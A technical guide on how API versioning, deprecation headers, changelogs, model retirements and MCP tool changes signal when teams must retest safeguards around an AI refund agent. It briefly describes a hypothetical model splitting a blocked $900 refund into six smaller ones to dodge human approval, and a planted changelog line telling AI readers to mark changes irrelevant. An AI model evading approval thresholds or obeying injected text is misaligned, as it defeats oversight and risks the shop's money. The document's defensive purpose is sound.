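Under semantic versioning, the optional "refund" field that the shop adds to order cancellations belongs in a minor release, which the major-release trigger is designed to skip. Serbout and Pautasso found 1,259 version changes that added an optional field to a request body. Of these, 105 were major, 482 were minor and 627 were patches, which are supposed to contain only bug fixes. A team that retested on both major and minor releases would still have missed more than half of the 1,259 changes.

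The study classes the removal of an optional response field as non-breaking, and OpenAPI treats every field as optional unless the description lists it as required. If the shop never listed "amount" as required, it could delete the field that the monitor adds up, and oasdiff would report a compatible change. Of the 1,011 version changes that included this type of removal, 117 were major.

In the study, removing an authentication header is classed as undecidable, because an old client can keep sending its credentials to a server that ignores them. But the change could defeat a safeguard that relied on the agent lacking those credentials, since the agent would no longer need them.

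Serbout notes that comparing API descriptions does not capture changes in meaning, so it would miss a switch of "amount" from dollars to the customer's currency. In an example from Chen, Bi and colleagues, a new default setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn raised a model's accuracy from 5% to 82% without any error or any edit to the program that used it. The program's owner would have had no more warning if accuracy had fallen. Java research cited by Hassnain found two to four times as many APIs with breaks in behaviour as with breaks in their signatures, the names and types that automatic checkers compare.

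In the other direction, many breaking changes, such as a new required field on POST /refunds, would only make the agent's calls fail.

SecurityScorecard's *Changelog*, which the company generates with oasdiff, describes new operations and optional fields as "Safe for callers to ignore until they want the new capability". This is good advice for developers of ordinary clients, but not for teams whose agents build their own requests.

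*ECM Contracts* (2026) proposes a version scheme for software modules that control robots. A change counts as major if it alters the permissions a module needs or how it recovers from errors, even when the calls look the same. If the shop adopted a similar rule, it would need a new major version number for its queued refunds, whose misleading timeouts led the agent to pay twice. The rule would not clearly cover the new cancellation field, which changes neither permissions nor error recovery.

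### When a provider's numbers deserve some trust

Some providers are more careful than the poor average. To find them, a team can first check whether a provider states that it follows semantic versioning. If the provider also publishes its old OpenAPI descriptions, the team can run oasdiff on each pair of successive releases and count the minor and patch releases that contained breaking changes.

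A short record without breaking changes is weak evidence that a provider rarely makes them. If a share p of a provider's minor and patch releases contain a breaking change, and releases are independent, the probability of seeing n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)^n. With 20 clean releases, this falls below 5% once p exceeds 14%, so the team can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than that. With five clean releases, the limit is 45%, which is only slightly below the rate for the average web API in the study.

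Most of the APIs in the study were too young for this test, with an average of 5.2 version changes each. The group of 517 averaged about three, compared with more than seven for the non-compliant APIs, so some of the 517 may have complied only because they had fewer version changes in which to break the rules.

Version numbers are useful to a safeguard team when the provider has a long record of following semantic versioning. The team can then expect a major release to make calls fail and remove fields. Minor releases deserve the most attention, because a provider that follows the rules uses them to add operations and optional fields. Patches are less urgent, though they can still change behaviour in ways that oasdiff can't detect.

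## Deprecation and Sunset headers and the OpenAPI deprecated flag

A version number covers a whole release, but the Deprecation and Sunset HTTP headers can identify a single endpoint. A provider's server can include them in the response to an ordinary call, such as POST /refunds. The Deprecation header warns that the endpoint is deprecated, and the Sunset header gives the date on which it should stop working. The OpenAPI `deprecated` flag similarly marks an operation, parameter or field as deprecated in the API description.

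The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the specifications for both headers. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019), or RFC 8594, is an informational document, not a standard. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025), or RFC 9745, is on the IETF's standards track. Neither document requires providers to send the header it defines.

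| | Deprecation header | Sunset header | OpenAPI flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Response to a call | Response to a call | API description file |
| Value | Date on which the deprecation takes effect | Date on which the resource should stop responding | True or false |
| Date format | Seconds since the start of 1970 | Written out, ending in GMT | No date |
| Smallest thing it can mark | One resource | One resource | One parameter or field |

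### A response, line by line

Suppose the shop has added POST /payments/refunds and plans to retire the old POST /refunds. In early December 2026, the agent makes an ordinary $180 refund through the old endpoint and receives the response below. The two dates in the response come from a sample in *Communicating API Retirement to Users* (Dale, 2026), a developer's guide for API owners.

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
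Content-Type: application/json
Deprecation: @1798761599
Sunset: Wed, 30 Jun 2027 23:59:59 GMT
Link: </docs/refunds-move>; rel="deprecation"; type="text/html"
Link: </docs/retirement>; rel="sunset"; type="text/html"

{"customer": "C-1042", "amount": 180}
```

- **Status line.** Code 200 means that the refund succeeded. A program that checks only the status code will notice nothing unusual.
- **Content-Type.** The data at the end is in JSON, a common text format.
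- **Deprecation.** The number after the @ counts seconds since the start of 1970 and works out to the last second of December 31, 2026. The date is still ahead, so the endpoint is not yet deprecated. A past date would mean that it already was.
- **Sunset.** The shop expects the endpoint to stop responding at the end of June 2027, 181 days later. This header uses the older written date format.
- **First Link.** The label "deprecation" marks a link to documentation about the deprecation, which may include a timetable and a guide to the replacement.
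- **Second Link.** The label "sunset" marks a link to the shop's retirement policy, to details of this retirement, or to advice on what to use instead.
- **Data.** The "amount" field is where it always was, so the monitor still works.

A provider may send the "deprecation" link without a Deprecation header. In that case nothing is deprecated yet, and the link only leads to the provider's general policy. A script that searches the headers for the word "deprecation" would therefore raise false alarms.

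The Sunset date must not be earlier than the Deprecation date. A program has to convert both dates to one format before it can compare them. If the Sunset date is earlier, Dalal and Wilde advise developers to ask the provider, since the headers are probably misconfigured. Until the provider answers, a safeguard team should plan around the earlier date.

### Dates that a strict parser rejects

A sample Sunset header in RFC 9745 breaks the rules for Sunset headers because it ends in "UTC". According to *date format*, a page from an HTTP test suite, HTTP dates give the time in UTC but label it "GMT". RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) lists a request to replace GMT with "+0000" as rejected.

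The mistake appears to be an editing slip. The December 2023 draft, *The Deprecation HTTP Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2023), used GMT in both the explanation and the sample. By September 2024 both had changed to UTC, which is correct in the explanation but not in the sample.

A developer who copies the sample will send dates that some clients can't read. In Python, a hand-written pattern that ends in "GMT" fails on the sample, while the standard library's parsedate_to_datetime function accepts it. Wilde's RFC also has a flawed sample, "Sat, 31 Dec 2018". That date was a Monday, so a parser that checks the weekday would reject it. The RFC Editor received a similar report in 2026 about another HTTP standard, where a sample used "November" instead of the required "Nov".

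A server built to an early draft of the Deprecation header may still send the date in written form, such as "Thu, 31 Dec 2026 23:59:59 GMT", which is incompatible with the later @ form. Dalal and Wilde switched to the @ form only in the December 2023 draft.

These details matter to a safeguard team because a parser often returns an empty value when it can't read a date. The program then behaves as if the provider had sent no header, and the team misses the warning. Comments in MediaWiki's *includes/Rest/HeaderParser/HttpDate.php* quote an earlier HTTP standard as encouraging recipients to parse dates tolerantly unless a header's definition forbids it. A team can follow that advice by accepting both formats and both abbreviations, storing the original text, and raising an alert when a date is still unreadable.

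### Which endpoints a header covers

By default, each header applies only to the resource that returned it, where a resource is whatever a web address identifies, such as /refunds. But both RFCs let a provider define a wider scope. For example, a provider might send the Deprecation header only on the API's home document, the page at its root address, and state in its documentation that this header covers the whole API.

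Clients that don't know about this rule will miss the warning. The shop's agent looks up orders and issues refunds, so it has no reason to request the home document. Its logs could contain thousands of responses without a Deprecation header until POST /refunds stops working. Dalal and Wilde acknowledge that developers would have to inspect the home document periodically. A scheduled program can do this with one request a day for each API, but someone still has to read the documentation once to find out what a header on that page would cover.

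A Deprecation header's scope can also be too wide to be useful. GraphQL APIs such as Shopify's usually serve every operation from one address, so the header would, read literally, apply to the entire API. Apollo, which makes GraphQL software, avoids this by sending the header when a client uses a deprecated part of the API, according to an implementation list in the September 2024 draft of *The Deprecation HTTP Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2024). A team that receives such a header has to check the query to find which part is deprecated.

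### Which date calls for a retest

RFC 9745 states that deprecation "does not change any behavior of the resource", but that once the deprecation date has passed, developers must no longer assume that the resource will behave as it did before. Deprecation therefore removes a reason to expect that an endpoint will stay the same, and a safeguard's old test result depends on that expectation.

When the header first appears, the more urgent task is to test the replacement. There is little point in repeating the March tests on POST /refunds, which should work as it did the day before. Providers often deprecate an endpoint because they already offer another one, and in the example POST /payments/refunds is live but the refund rule does not match it. An agent with a general-purpose HTTP tool that passes response headers to the model could follow the link, read the migration guide and switch by itself.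 The Deprecation header contains no information about the replacement, so somebody has to follow the link to find it.

Tests of the old endpoint become useful again once the deprecation date has passed. Even if the provider follows the RFC, Dalal and Wilde accept that a deprecated resource may become less efficient and respond more slowly. Slower responses cause more timeouts, which increase the risk of double refunds. Dale also suggests that brownouts can begin on the deprecation date, with the provider making the API temporarily unavailable so that developers notice the coming retirement. The team should therefore start with the tests of timeouts and retries.

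The Sunset header gives a weaker reason to retest, because it indicates only that the resource is expected to become unavailable on a given date. Wilde states that it implies nothing about whether or how often the resource will change before then. After that date, clients can expect error codes, redirects to another address, or no connection. An error stops refunds but doesn't put the shop's money at risk. A redirect needs more care because it gives the client the new address, and later calls may go straight there. The Sunset date is best treated as the deadline for making the safeguard work on the replacement.

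The sunset date is a poor guide to when a team can delete its old rules. Both RFCs describe their headers as hints. The provider may postpone or withdraw the date, and a proxy may have inserted the header. If the team removes its rule for POST /refunds on July 1, 2027 and the endpoint still works, the agent will have an unguarded way to pay out money. The team should keep the rule until test calls show that the endpoint is gone, and preferably for some time after that.

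Some Sunset headers have nothing to do with API changes. Wilde says the header can also be used for temporary resources, such as a pending order that will disappear unless the customer confirms it, and for archived records that must by law be deleted after a fixed period. For this reason, a developer objected to treating every Sunset header as a warning in *Clarification on 'Sunset' header*, a message to an IETF mailing list. An agent that handles 300 pending orders a day could receive 300 such headers. A team can avoid most of these false alarms by ignoring Sunset headers on individual orders and records unless they come with a Deprecation header.

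### The OpenAPI flag

In an OpenAPI description, a provider marks an operation as deprecated by adding the line `deprecated: true`. Since the flag is in a file, a team can check every operation in the API, including those its agent has never called. Deprecation and Sunset headers arrive only in response to calls, so a team won't see them for an endpoint its agent hasn't called yet.

The flag is also more precise than a header, which can't single out a parameter or a response field. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) examined 1,368 APIs and found 219 whose descriptions mentioned deprecation, either with the flag or in their text. On average across these APIs, 46% of the affected operations had a deprecated request parameter, 42% had a deprecated part in the response, and only 24% were deprecated as a whole. (These categories can overlap.) If the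 shop planned to replace "amount" with "refund_total", a flag on "amount" would warn the team that runs the monitor, but a Deprecation header would only show that something about /refunds was deprecated.

The flag's main weakness is that it has no date. Lightrun's *oai openapi specification enhanced operation deprecation and versioning* reproduces an October 2016 request to add one. Ten years later, the draft *OpenAPI 3.3 Proposal* would let a description hold enough information to generate the Deprecation, Sunset and Link headers automatically. Providers can already add a date with the x-sunset extension. oasdiff, the program Serbout and Pautasso used to compare API descriptions, treats the removal of an operation before its x-sunset date as a breaking change, according to oasdiff's *API DEPRECATION*. It can also require a minimum notice period, such as 30 days. The check is meant for providers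 to run on their own files, but customers can run it too.

Most deprecation notices contain no date in any form. Of Yasmin and colleagues' 219 APIs, 214 never gave a removal time in their descriptions. For 73, the descriptions never suggested a replacement for any affected operation, so a safeguard team would have to work out for itself which endpoint to test next. The problem is still current. In *Find The Deprecated API Operations That Never Say When They Go Away* (Lane, 2026), the API consultant Kin Lane calls setting the deprecated flag "the easy part".

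API Evangelist (2026), an article on Lane's website, gives an example that resembles the refund case. It uses an overlay, a file of edits that a provider applies to an OpenAPI description, to deprecate a cancel operation in favour of a refund flow. The flag appears on the cancel operation, but a safeguard team needs to examine the refund flow that replaces it. The article also praises overlays because a provider can roll them back. A team that compares API descriptions should therefore record when a flag disappears, since the provider may have cancelled the retirement.

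### How many providers use the headers

API Evangelist's *Deprecation* reports a search of 119,030 API description files from 26,641 providers. Three providers (about one in 8,900) declared the Deprecation header, and six (about one in 4,400) declared Sunset. According to the site's page on *Sunset*, the Deprecation declarations span 652 files and the Sunset declarations span 787. The catalogue has probably grown since. *Translating The First Batch Of API Operations Into Real World Capabilities* (Lane, 2026) reports that a related index, APIs.io, listed more than 43,900 providers by late November 2026.

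A low count is partly expected, because a provider with nothing to retire has no reason to send either header. A fairer comparison would include only providers that have deprecated something. In Yasmin and colleagues' sample, 16% of APIs had done so. If the same share applied to the 26,641 providers, about 4,300 would have had a use for the Deprecation header, and three is still less than 0.1% of those.

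The search also covered declarations in files, not the responses that servers send. Some servers may send the headers without declaring them, and some providers may declare a header that they have never sent. Others use different names. Dalal and Wilde's 2024 draft lists six organizations that use or recommend the Deprecation header, including the retailer Zalando, and five that signal deprecation in another way:

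- Zapier sends X-API-Deprecation-Date and X-API-Deprecation-Info.
- IBM sends a header called Deprecated.
- PayPal sends PayPal-Deprecated.
- Clearbit sends X-API-Warn.
- Ultipro sends the general-purpose Warning header with code 299.

According to the draft, nobody checked the entries in its list, and the final RFC omits the list. The list still gives a team useful extra names to look for. Yasmin and colleagues looked for warnings in API responses under any name and found them in only three of their 219 APIs. Jira used a custom header, Kubernetes used the Warning header, and NBA Stats put a message in its 404 error, which a client sees only after the call has failed.

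Nobody appears to have published a count of the Deprecation and Sunset headers in live API traffic. HTTP Archive, a regular crawl of public websites that is often used to measure header use, covers only public traffic from visitors who are not logged in, as Hofmann (2025) pointed out when discussing a different header. It therefore misses most calls that an agent makes with a company's credentials. API Evangelist suggests a simpler check, which is to send the provider a request without credentials and look for a Sunset header in the response. This can miss servers that leave the header out of their "not authorized" errors. A team can measure header use better with its own gateway logs, which show how many of its providers send the headers on the endpoints its agent uses.

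### How often deprecation comes before removal

No study has measured how reliably the headers announce removals, but researchers have examined the OpenAPI flag. The largest study, *To deprecate or to simply drop operations?* (Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso, 2022), tracked the operations in 41,627 APIs through successive saved versions of their OpenAPI descriptions on GitHub. It counted an operation as deprecated if it carried the flag or if its text description used a word such as "deprecated".

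They found 67,577 removed operations and only 466 that developers had deprecated first. The study's text presents the 466 as part of the 67,577, but its table shows that the larger number contains only operations that went straight from existing to removed. The two numbers should therefore be added:

- recall = 466 / (466 + 67,577) = 0.7%

The rounded result is the same if the larger number includes the 466. A team that retested only when an operation was marked as deprecated would have missed more than 99% of the removals.

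Precision is harder to establish. The study reports that 419 operations with the explicit flag were later removed and 7,669 were still deprecated at the end:

- precision = 419 / (419 + 7,669) = 5.2%

However, the study's diagram of operation states shows only 2,136 operations still deprecated at the end, counting every way developers marked them. With that number, precision would be 466 / (466 + 2,136), or 18%. The study does not explain the difference.

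Neither figure makes the flag a good predictor of removal. Developers removed about 15% of all operations in the collection, so a randomly chosen operation was about as likely to be removed as a deprecated one, or more likely if the 5.2% figure is right. One possible reason is that developers who use the flag also tend to avoid breaking old clients. Another is that the study's data end in December 2021, and developers may have removed some of the deprecated operations since then.

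By either count, more than 80% of deprecated operations were still in the API description when the study ended. If a team relaxes its checks on POST /refunds because the shop has deprecated it, the endpoint will usually still be able to pay out money.

For deprecated operations that developers eventually removed, the median time from deprecation to removal was 9.8 days, although the average was 66 days and the longest case took more than three and a half years. A team that compared API descriptions once a month would have found many of these operations already gone.

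Like the GitHub histories behind the version-number results, the data may include many drafts. Developers later restored about 11% of the removed operations, after a median of about two days. Much of this probably reflects people editing a file rather than a provider closing a service, so recall for established commercial APIs could be considerably higher than 0.7%.

Yasmin and colleagues' sample is closer to such APIs, since it came from the curated collection APIs.guru. They found 251 versions that introduced breaking changes, and in 32 cases (12.7%) the previous version had mentioned deprecation anywhere. They did not check whether the deprecated items were the ones that changed, so 12.7% is an upper limit on recall. The result also mostly reflects one company, as 102 of the 133 APIs behind these versions belonged to Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Google did much better, with 9 of its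 13 APIs always mentioning deprecation before a breaking change. A team's own providers may therefore be far from the average in either direction.

Both studies are several years old, and the Deprecation header became a standard only in 2025. Newer evidence is less direct but does not suggest that developers' habits have improved much. Serbout and Pautasso's version-number data, which run to January 2024, still contain many paths that developers removed without deprecating them first.

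### The case for reading a rare signal

API Evangelist blames providers for the low numbers, complaining that they announce changes in blog posts and in emails to people who have since left the company, so an agent can't learn that it is calling something scheduled for removal. *Deprecation (Lifecycle)* asks providers to use the headers, the OpenAPI flag and the changelog together. API Evangelist also offers an automatic rule, *OpenAPI Operation Deprecated Sunset Info*, that reminds providers to add a Sunset header to any deprecated operation. It recommends that providers send the Deprecation header as soon as they decide to deprecate something and continue sending Sunset until the shutdown, so that a client that starts using the API in the last week gets the same warning as everyone else.

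A safeguard team can monitor the headers with almost no effort. A gateway that already logs the agent's calls can store three more headers and raise an alert the first time one of them appears on an endpoint. A relevant alert gives the team a date to put in the calendar, which it would not get from a semantic version number or the OpenAPI flag. Ruling out an irrelevant alert takes perhaps an hour of reading a migration guide.

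The gateway is a better place to check for these headers than the agent's own tool, because many tools pass only the response data to the model and discard the headers. Some client libraries do report them. Ketting, for example, prints a console warning when a program uses a deprecated resource, according to the developer who wrote to the IETF list. But nobody may be reading the console on a server where an agent runs unattended.

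This argument is convincing as long as the team does not treat the absence of a header as reassuring. In Di Lauro and colleagues' data, developers removed 14.7% of the operations they had never marked as deprecated, almost the same share as for all operations.

Some providers publish change dates or send them to customers but do not put them in a header. API Evangelist points out that European payment rules require banks to give outside companies notice and a testing period before changing an interface, and that Australia's Consumer Data Standards publish retirement schedules. A team whose agent makes payments through a bank's API can enter such dates in its retest calendar by hand.

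## Provider changelogs and the notice they give

Few providers send deprecation headers, so developers learn about most API changes by reading about them. Providers publish changelogs, also called release notes, which list changes in date order. Some also list planned removals on a separate page, send emails, or offer an RSS feed, which a program can check automatically for new entries.

OpenAI's deprecations page lists notices given on seven dates between June and October 2026, but the company's changelog includes only those from June 3 and August 26. A team that followed only the changelog would have missed the notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down in January 2027. A person can follow the changelog's link to the deprecations page, but a program that reads only the entries would miss the other notices.

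OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model, so a company whose agent runs through another firm's account may not be notified. In the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that a shutdown email about speech models had no matching entry on the deprecations page. The page now lists those models, with a notice date of October 1.

### The facts a program needs

To schedule a retest, a program needs the affected endpoint or field, the kind of change, the announcement date, the first date on which behaviour may differ, and the date the old behaviour ends. *API deprecations*, a page from the web security and networking company Cloudflare, supplies many of these. Most of its entries have labelled dates and a list of affected endpoints, but 11 of the 28 entries from 2025 and 2026 have no line for the end-of-life date. Two of the 11 give a date under another label,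 and for the rest the reader has to guess or search the text.

The label "Deprecation date" can also mean different things. In the October 2026 entry on Radar, a service that publishes internet statistics, it is the day of the announcement, six months before the endpoints stop working. In a December 2024 entry on a field called self_hosted_domains, it is the day the API stops accepting the field, nearly a year later. For a discontinued feature called Auto Minify, the current page labels August 5, 2024 the "Deprecation date", while an older copy, Cloudflare's *API v4 deprecations*, labels it the "End of life date".

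Even the date at the top of an entry can be misleading. Cloudflare's notice about its old domain-registration endpoints is headed June 29, 2026, but gives April 10 as the deprecation date and September 27 as the end date. That is 90 days' notice counting from the heading, or 170 counting from the deprecation date. Another entry has a heading 15 days later than the end date it announces. Cloudflare probably changes the heading when it edits an entry. It seems to have done so in July 2026, when it postponed the end of an endpoint for website settings from September 15, 2026 to March 31, 2027.

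Few notices state the kind of change in machine-readable form. OpenAI labels changelog entries as "Feature", "Update", "Fix" or "Announcement", but they don't separate breaking changes from additive ones. In October 2026, 15 of the changelog's 19 entries were features. A team that skipped features would have missed a tool that lets an agent schedule its own follow-up tasks.

### How much notice providers gave in 2026

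A notice period is the time between a change's announcement and the first day on which behaviour may differ. The table below gives examples from Cloudflare, OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and release notes, Google's Gemini API changelog, and GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which concerns its programming assistant, Copilot. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

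| Change | Announced | First difference | End | Days to first difference | Days to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5 shuts down | June 11 | December 11 | December 11 | 183 | 183 |
| Cloudflare: old Radar endpoints end | October 2 | April 2, 2027 | April 2, 2027 | 182 | 182 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down | October 14 | January 14, 2027 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | 92 |
| Cloudflare: foundation_dns setting replaced | July 27 | October 26 | November 23 | 91 | 119 |
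| Cloudflare: account names limited to 65 characters | July 22 | September 27 | September 27 | 67 | 67 |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 retires | September 30 | November 30 | November 30 | 61 | 61 |
| Anthropic: fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 ends | October 30 | November 30 | November 30 | 31 | 31 |
| GitHub: two Gemini models leave Copilot | July 2 | July 31 | July 31 | 29 | 29 |
| Google: Interactions API changes format | May 6 | May 26 | June 8 | 20 | 33 |
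| Google: first Antigravity agent shuts down | September 17 | October 5 | October 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced | October 8 | October 8 | October 8 | 0 | 0 |

Google may have warned customers about the October 8 replacement by email or elsewhere, but its changelog has no earlier notice.

The foundation_dns entry shows why the end date can be the wrong deadline. DNS translates website names into network addresses, and the setting records whether a customer uses Cloudflare's advanced name servers. From October 26, the API gradually began to report these servers as "cloudflare.advanced" instead of "cloudflare.standard". It did not start to drop the old foundation_dns field until November 23. A safeguard team that worked towards the end-of-life date could have finished its retest four weeks after the responses first changed. Cloudflare expected the October change to take seven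 days to reach all accounts, so a test on one account that week might not have matched the responses the agent received on another.

Google's Interactions API followed the same pattern. Google made the new response format the default 13 days before it removed the old one. The new format replaces the "outputs" part of the response with "steps", so a monitor that looked for "outputs" could have found nothing from the day the default changed.

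Sometimes the provider retires the safeguard itself. Cloudflare's Audit SSH rules help customers audit SSH, a common way to control remote computers. Customers have been unable to create these rules through the API since November 2025 or edit them since January 15, 2026, and all remaining rules were due to stop working on July 15. A team whose tests found a gap in one of these rules in March could not have fixed it, even though the rule was still running.

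Many providers publish a minimum notice period. Anthropic promises at least 60 days before it retires a public model, and its last five retirement announcements gave 60 to 62 days. The four it made between January and October 2025 gave 76 to 189 days, so a team that planned around those longer periods would now run out of time. The promise doesn't cover features such as fast mode, which had only 31 days' notice.

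OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and gives no reason for the shorter notice on its deprecations page. For preview models, OpenAI says it may give as little as two weeks' notice.

Short notice periods also mean that teams need to check changelogs more often. A team that read Google's changelog on the first of each month would have learned about the Antigravity shutdown on October 1, four days before it happened.

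### When the agent's own model retires

Several of these notices concern AI models, and a safeguard's test result can depend on the model as much as on the API. In the refund example, the rule that sends refunds above $200 to a human works the same way for any model. But the 60 scripted attacks also tested the model's behavior, including whether it followed hidden instructions and what it did when a call was blocked. Suppose the old model stopped when a $900 refund went to the human queue, while its replacement tries six refunds of $150. None of these needs approval, and the monitor raises an alert only after the fourth.

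A new model can also lack a feature that a safeguard relies on. Anthropic recommends replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to Anthropic's release notes, Sonnet 5.5 returns an error if a developer tries to force it to use a tool. A team that forced its agent to call a fraud check before every refund would need to run the check in its own code.

Google's hosted Antigravity agent shows how replacing a tool can make a rule stop working. The old version created and edited files with write_file. The new one creates them with write_to_file and edits them with replace_file_content. If a team runs these tools on its own computers and has a rule that blocks write_file calls outside one folder, the rule will match neither of the new names, just as the refund rule misses POST /payments/refunds.

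OpenAI advises developers to send representative requests to both models and compare their outputs, speed and cost. That is sensible for the client program, but representative requests don't include attacks, so a safeguard team needs to add its own tests.

The team should also check which model to test, because the provider may change its recommended replacement during the notice period. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini is GPT-5.4 mini, but OpenAI's deprecations page now recommends GPT-6.1 Terra. A team that tested early may have tested a model it will never use.

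### Aliases and silent replacements

An alias is a model name that the provider can redirect to a different model. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, and announced each update in its changelog the same day. Google's gemini-flash-latest works similarly, although in its model guide Google promises two weeks' notice by email. An agent that uses an alias can change models with no edit to its code or settings and no error in its logs.

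Developers can avoid this by naming a specific model, but the provider may still send their requests to a different one. Google's guide recommends specific "stable" models for most production apps, says that they "usually don't change", and gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example. On October 8, Google began sending requests for that model to gemini-3.6-flash. Requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for only eight weeks, now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

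Another such switch is due on December 15, when requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of providers' announcements. The notice explains that the two models share an API schema, "so existing integrations keep working". As with Shopify's expired API versions, no error would alert a safeguard team, whereas requests to Anthropic's retired models fail. Releasebot first recorded the December 1 notice on December 3, so a team relying on Releasebot would have lost two of the 14 days of notice.

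A company between the model's developer and the agent can also switch the model. Retell AI (2026), a platform for AI agents, announced that it would automatically move customers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Flash on May 25. In September, Google was still serving its 2.5 models to existing users and said they were not deprecated, so Retell AI's customers could not have learned of the switch from Google's changelog.

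A cloud platform can retire a model earlier or later than the model's developer does. In June 2026, Microsoft listed October 1 as the Azure retirement date for the last version of GPT-4o, 105 days before OpenAI's own shutdown date. Microsoft's date for GPT-5 was 57 days after OpenAI's. A team should follow the notices of the company that serves its model.

Behaviour can change even when the model and its name stay the same. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised developers whose requests include images to rerun their evaluations. A shop whose agent judges refund claims from photos of damaged goods would have had good reason to do so. Logging the model name returned with each response can reveal some model switches, but it would not have revealed this fix.

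### Turning prose into records

A program can detect some changes without interpreting prose. OpenAI's *List models* describes an API call that returns a shutdown date for each model, or an empty value if OpenAI hasn't announced one. A daily script can check that field for each model the team uses.

Other announcements need more work. Ordinary code can handle the regular parts and a language model the rest:

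1. Code downloads each page once a day, saves it and compares it with the previous copy. This catches edits to old entries, such as a postponed end date.
2. Code splits the page into entries and uses fixed patterns to find endpoints and labelled dates.
3. A language model reads one entry at a time and fills in a fixed list of fields. It must copy the words that support each value and leave a field empty if the entry doesn't contain the information.
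4. Code checks that the copied words appear in the entry and that the dates are valid and in a possible order. It passes anything doubtful to a person.

Cloudflare's foundation_dns entry would produce this record.

| Field | Value | Supporting words | Could a fixed pattern find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected part | foundation_dns and nameservers.type | "deprecated in the DNS settings endpoints" | Partly |
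| Kind of change | New response value, then removal of a field | "will no longer return or accept foundation_dns" | No |
| Announced | July 27, 2026 | "Deprecation date: July 27, 2026" | Yes |
| First difference | October 26, 2026 | "Beginning October 26, 2026" | Not reliably |
| End | November 23, 2026 | "End of life date: November 23, 2026" | Yes |

Fixed patterns alone would produce a record with 119 days' notice but miss the most important date. The main reason for using the language model is to find that date in the text.

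A record that accurately copies a provider's notice can still be wrong, because providers make mistakes. OpenAI's list of retiring models includes "gpt-4o-audio", but according to a reply in *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access*, no model has that name, and the real names all contain "preview". A program that searched a team's code for the exact name would find nothing and might report that the team was unaffected. It should pass any unknown name to a person to check. Records also have to be easy to withdraw. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an email from OpenAI, opens with a correction that one of the company's models is not being deprecated.

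Comparing saved copies can also reveal changes that the changelog omits. On September 16, 2026, TechDevNotes, a site that logs edits to Google's Gemini documentation, recorded that Google had revised its timetable for moving to a new type of API key. Google's changelog has no entry for this edit. The type of key matters to any safeguard that limits an agent's credentials.

The providers' pages have no figures on how accurately a program can extract such records, so a team has to measure this itself. It could take 60 past entries from its own providers, fill in the fields by hand, and compare them with the program's output field by field. An average across all fields would be misleading because first-difference dates are much harder to find than announcement dates. If the program gets all 60 first-difference dates right, the team can be 95% confident that its true error rate for those dates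 is below about 5%, assuming that future entries resemble the old ones.

The language model should treat changelog text as data and never as instructions. Much of the text consists of commands, and some are meant for AI systems. Retell AI's page begins with a pointer to an index of its documentation and the instruction "Use this file to discover all available pages before exploring further". OpenAI's deprecations page suggests asking its coding agent, Codex, to migrate a project to the recommended model. These instructions are harmless in themselves, but a language model that acted on the second could move the shop's agent to a new model before anyone tested the safeguard.

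An attacker who could edit a changelog, or a copy of it on another site, might add a line telling AI systems to record every change as irrelevant. The extraction model should therefore have no tools or credentials and should output only the fixed fields. The surrounding code can add a retest or move one earlier in response to a new record, but leave cancelling a retest or editing a safeguard to a person.

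## Change notices from tool servers

Many agents call APIs only through a tool server, usually one that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model has access to just the tools the server offers. Suppose the shop in the refund example runs such a server, with a tool called issue_refund that sends POST /refunds to the API.

This arrangement can hide an API change. If the shop moves refunds to POST /payments/refunds, its developers edit the server, and issue_refund looks the same. A rule that matches the tool's name keeps working, unlike a rule that matches the path. But the tool also looks the same if refunds now go into a queue and sometimes time out. The API's version, Deprecation and Sunset headers reach only the server, so the safeguard team's gateway never receives them when the provider hosts the server.

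A tool server can also change while the API stays the same. Its developers can rewrite a tool's description, add an argument or offer a new tool without an API release, so the API's changelog may not mention the change.

### What a tool definition contains

The client (here, the program that connects the model to tool servers) sends a tools/list request to get the available tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a definition of each tool with a name, description and argument schema. A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are hints about properties such as whether the tool is destructive.

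The Model Context Protocol has no version field for individual tools, and its list of proposals from late November 2026 includes none for versioning them. A developer can put a version in the tool's name, as in the specification's example DATA_EXPORT_v2, but a safeguard rule that matches the old name will then miss the new tool.

### The signals that MCP does provide

MCP itself has dated versions, called revisions. The current one is 2026-07-28, and according to the Model Context Protocol's versioning guide, the date changes only when the protocol changes incompatibly. The client states a revision on every request. If the server doesn't support it, Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) requires an error that lists the revisions the server does support, and the client can retry with one of those. In revisions up to 2025-11-25, the client and server agreed on a revision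 once, in a handshake at the start of a connection.

The date describes the format of the messages. A server could replace every one of its tools without changing it.

A protocol revision can weaken a safeguard. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server may now send log messages about a request only if that request specifies a log level. A monitor that relies on those messages will receive none after the upgrade unless the client specifies a log level in each request.

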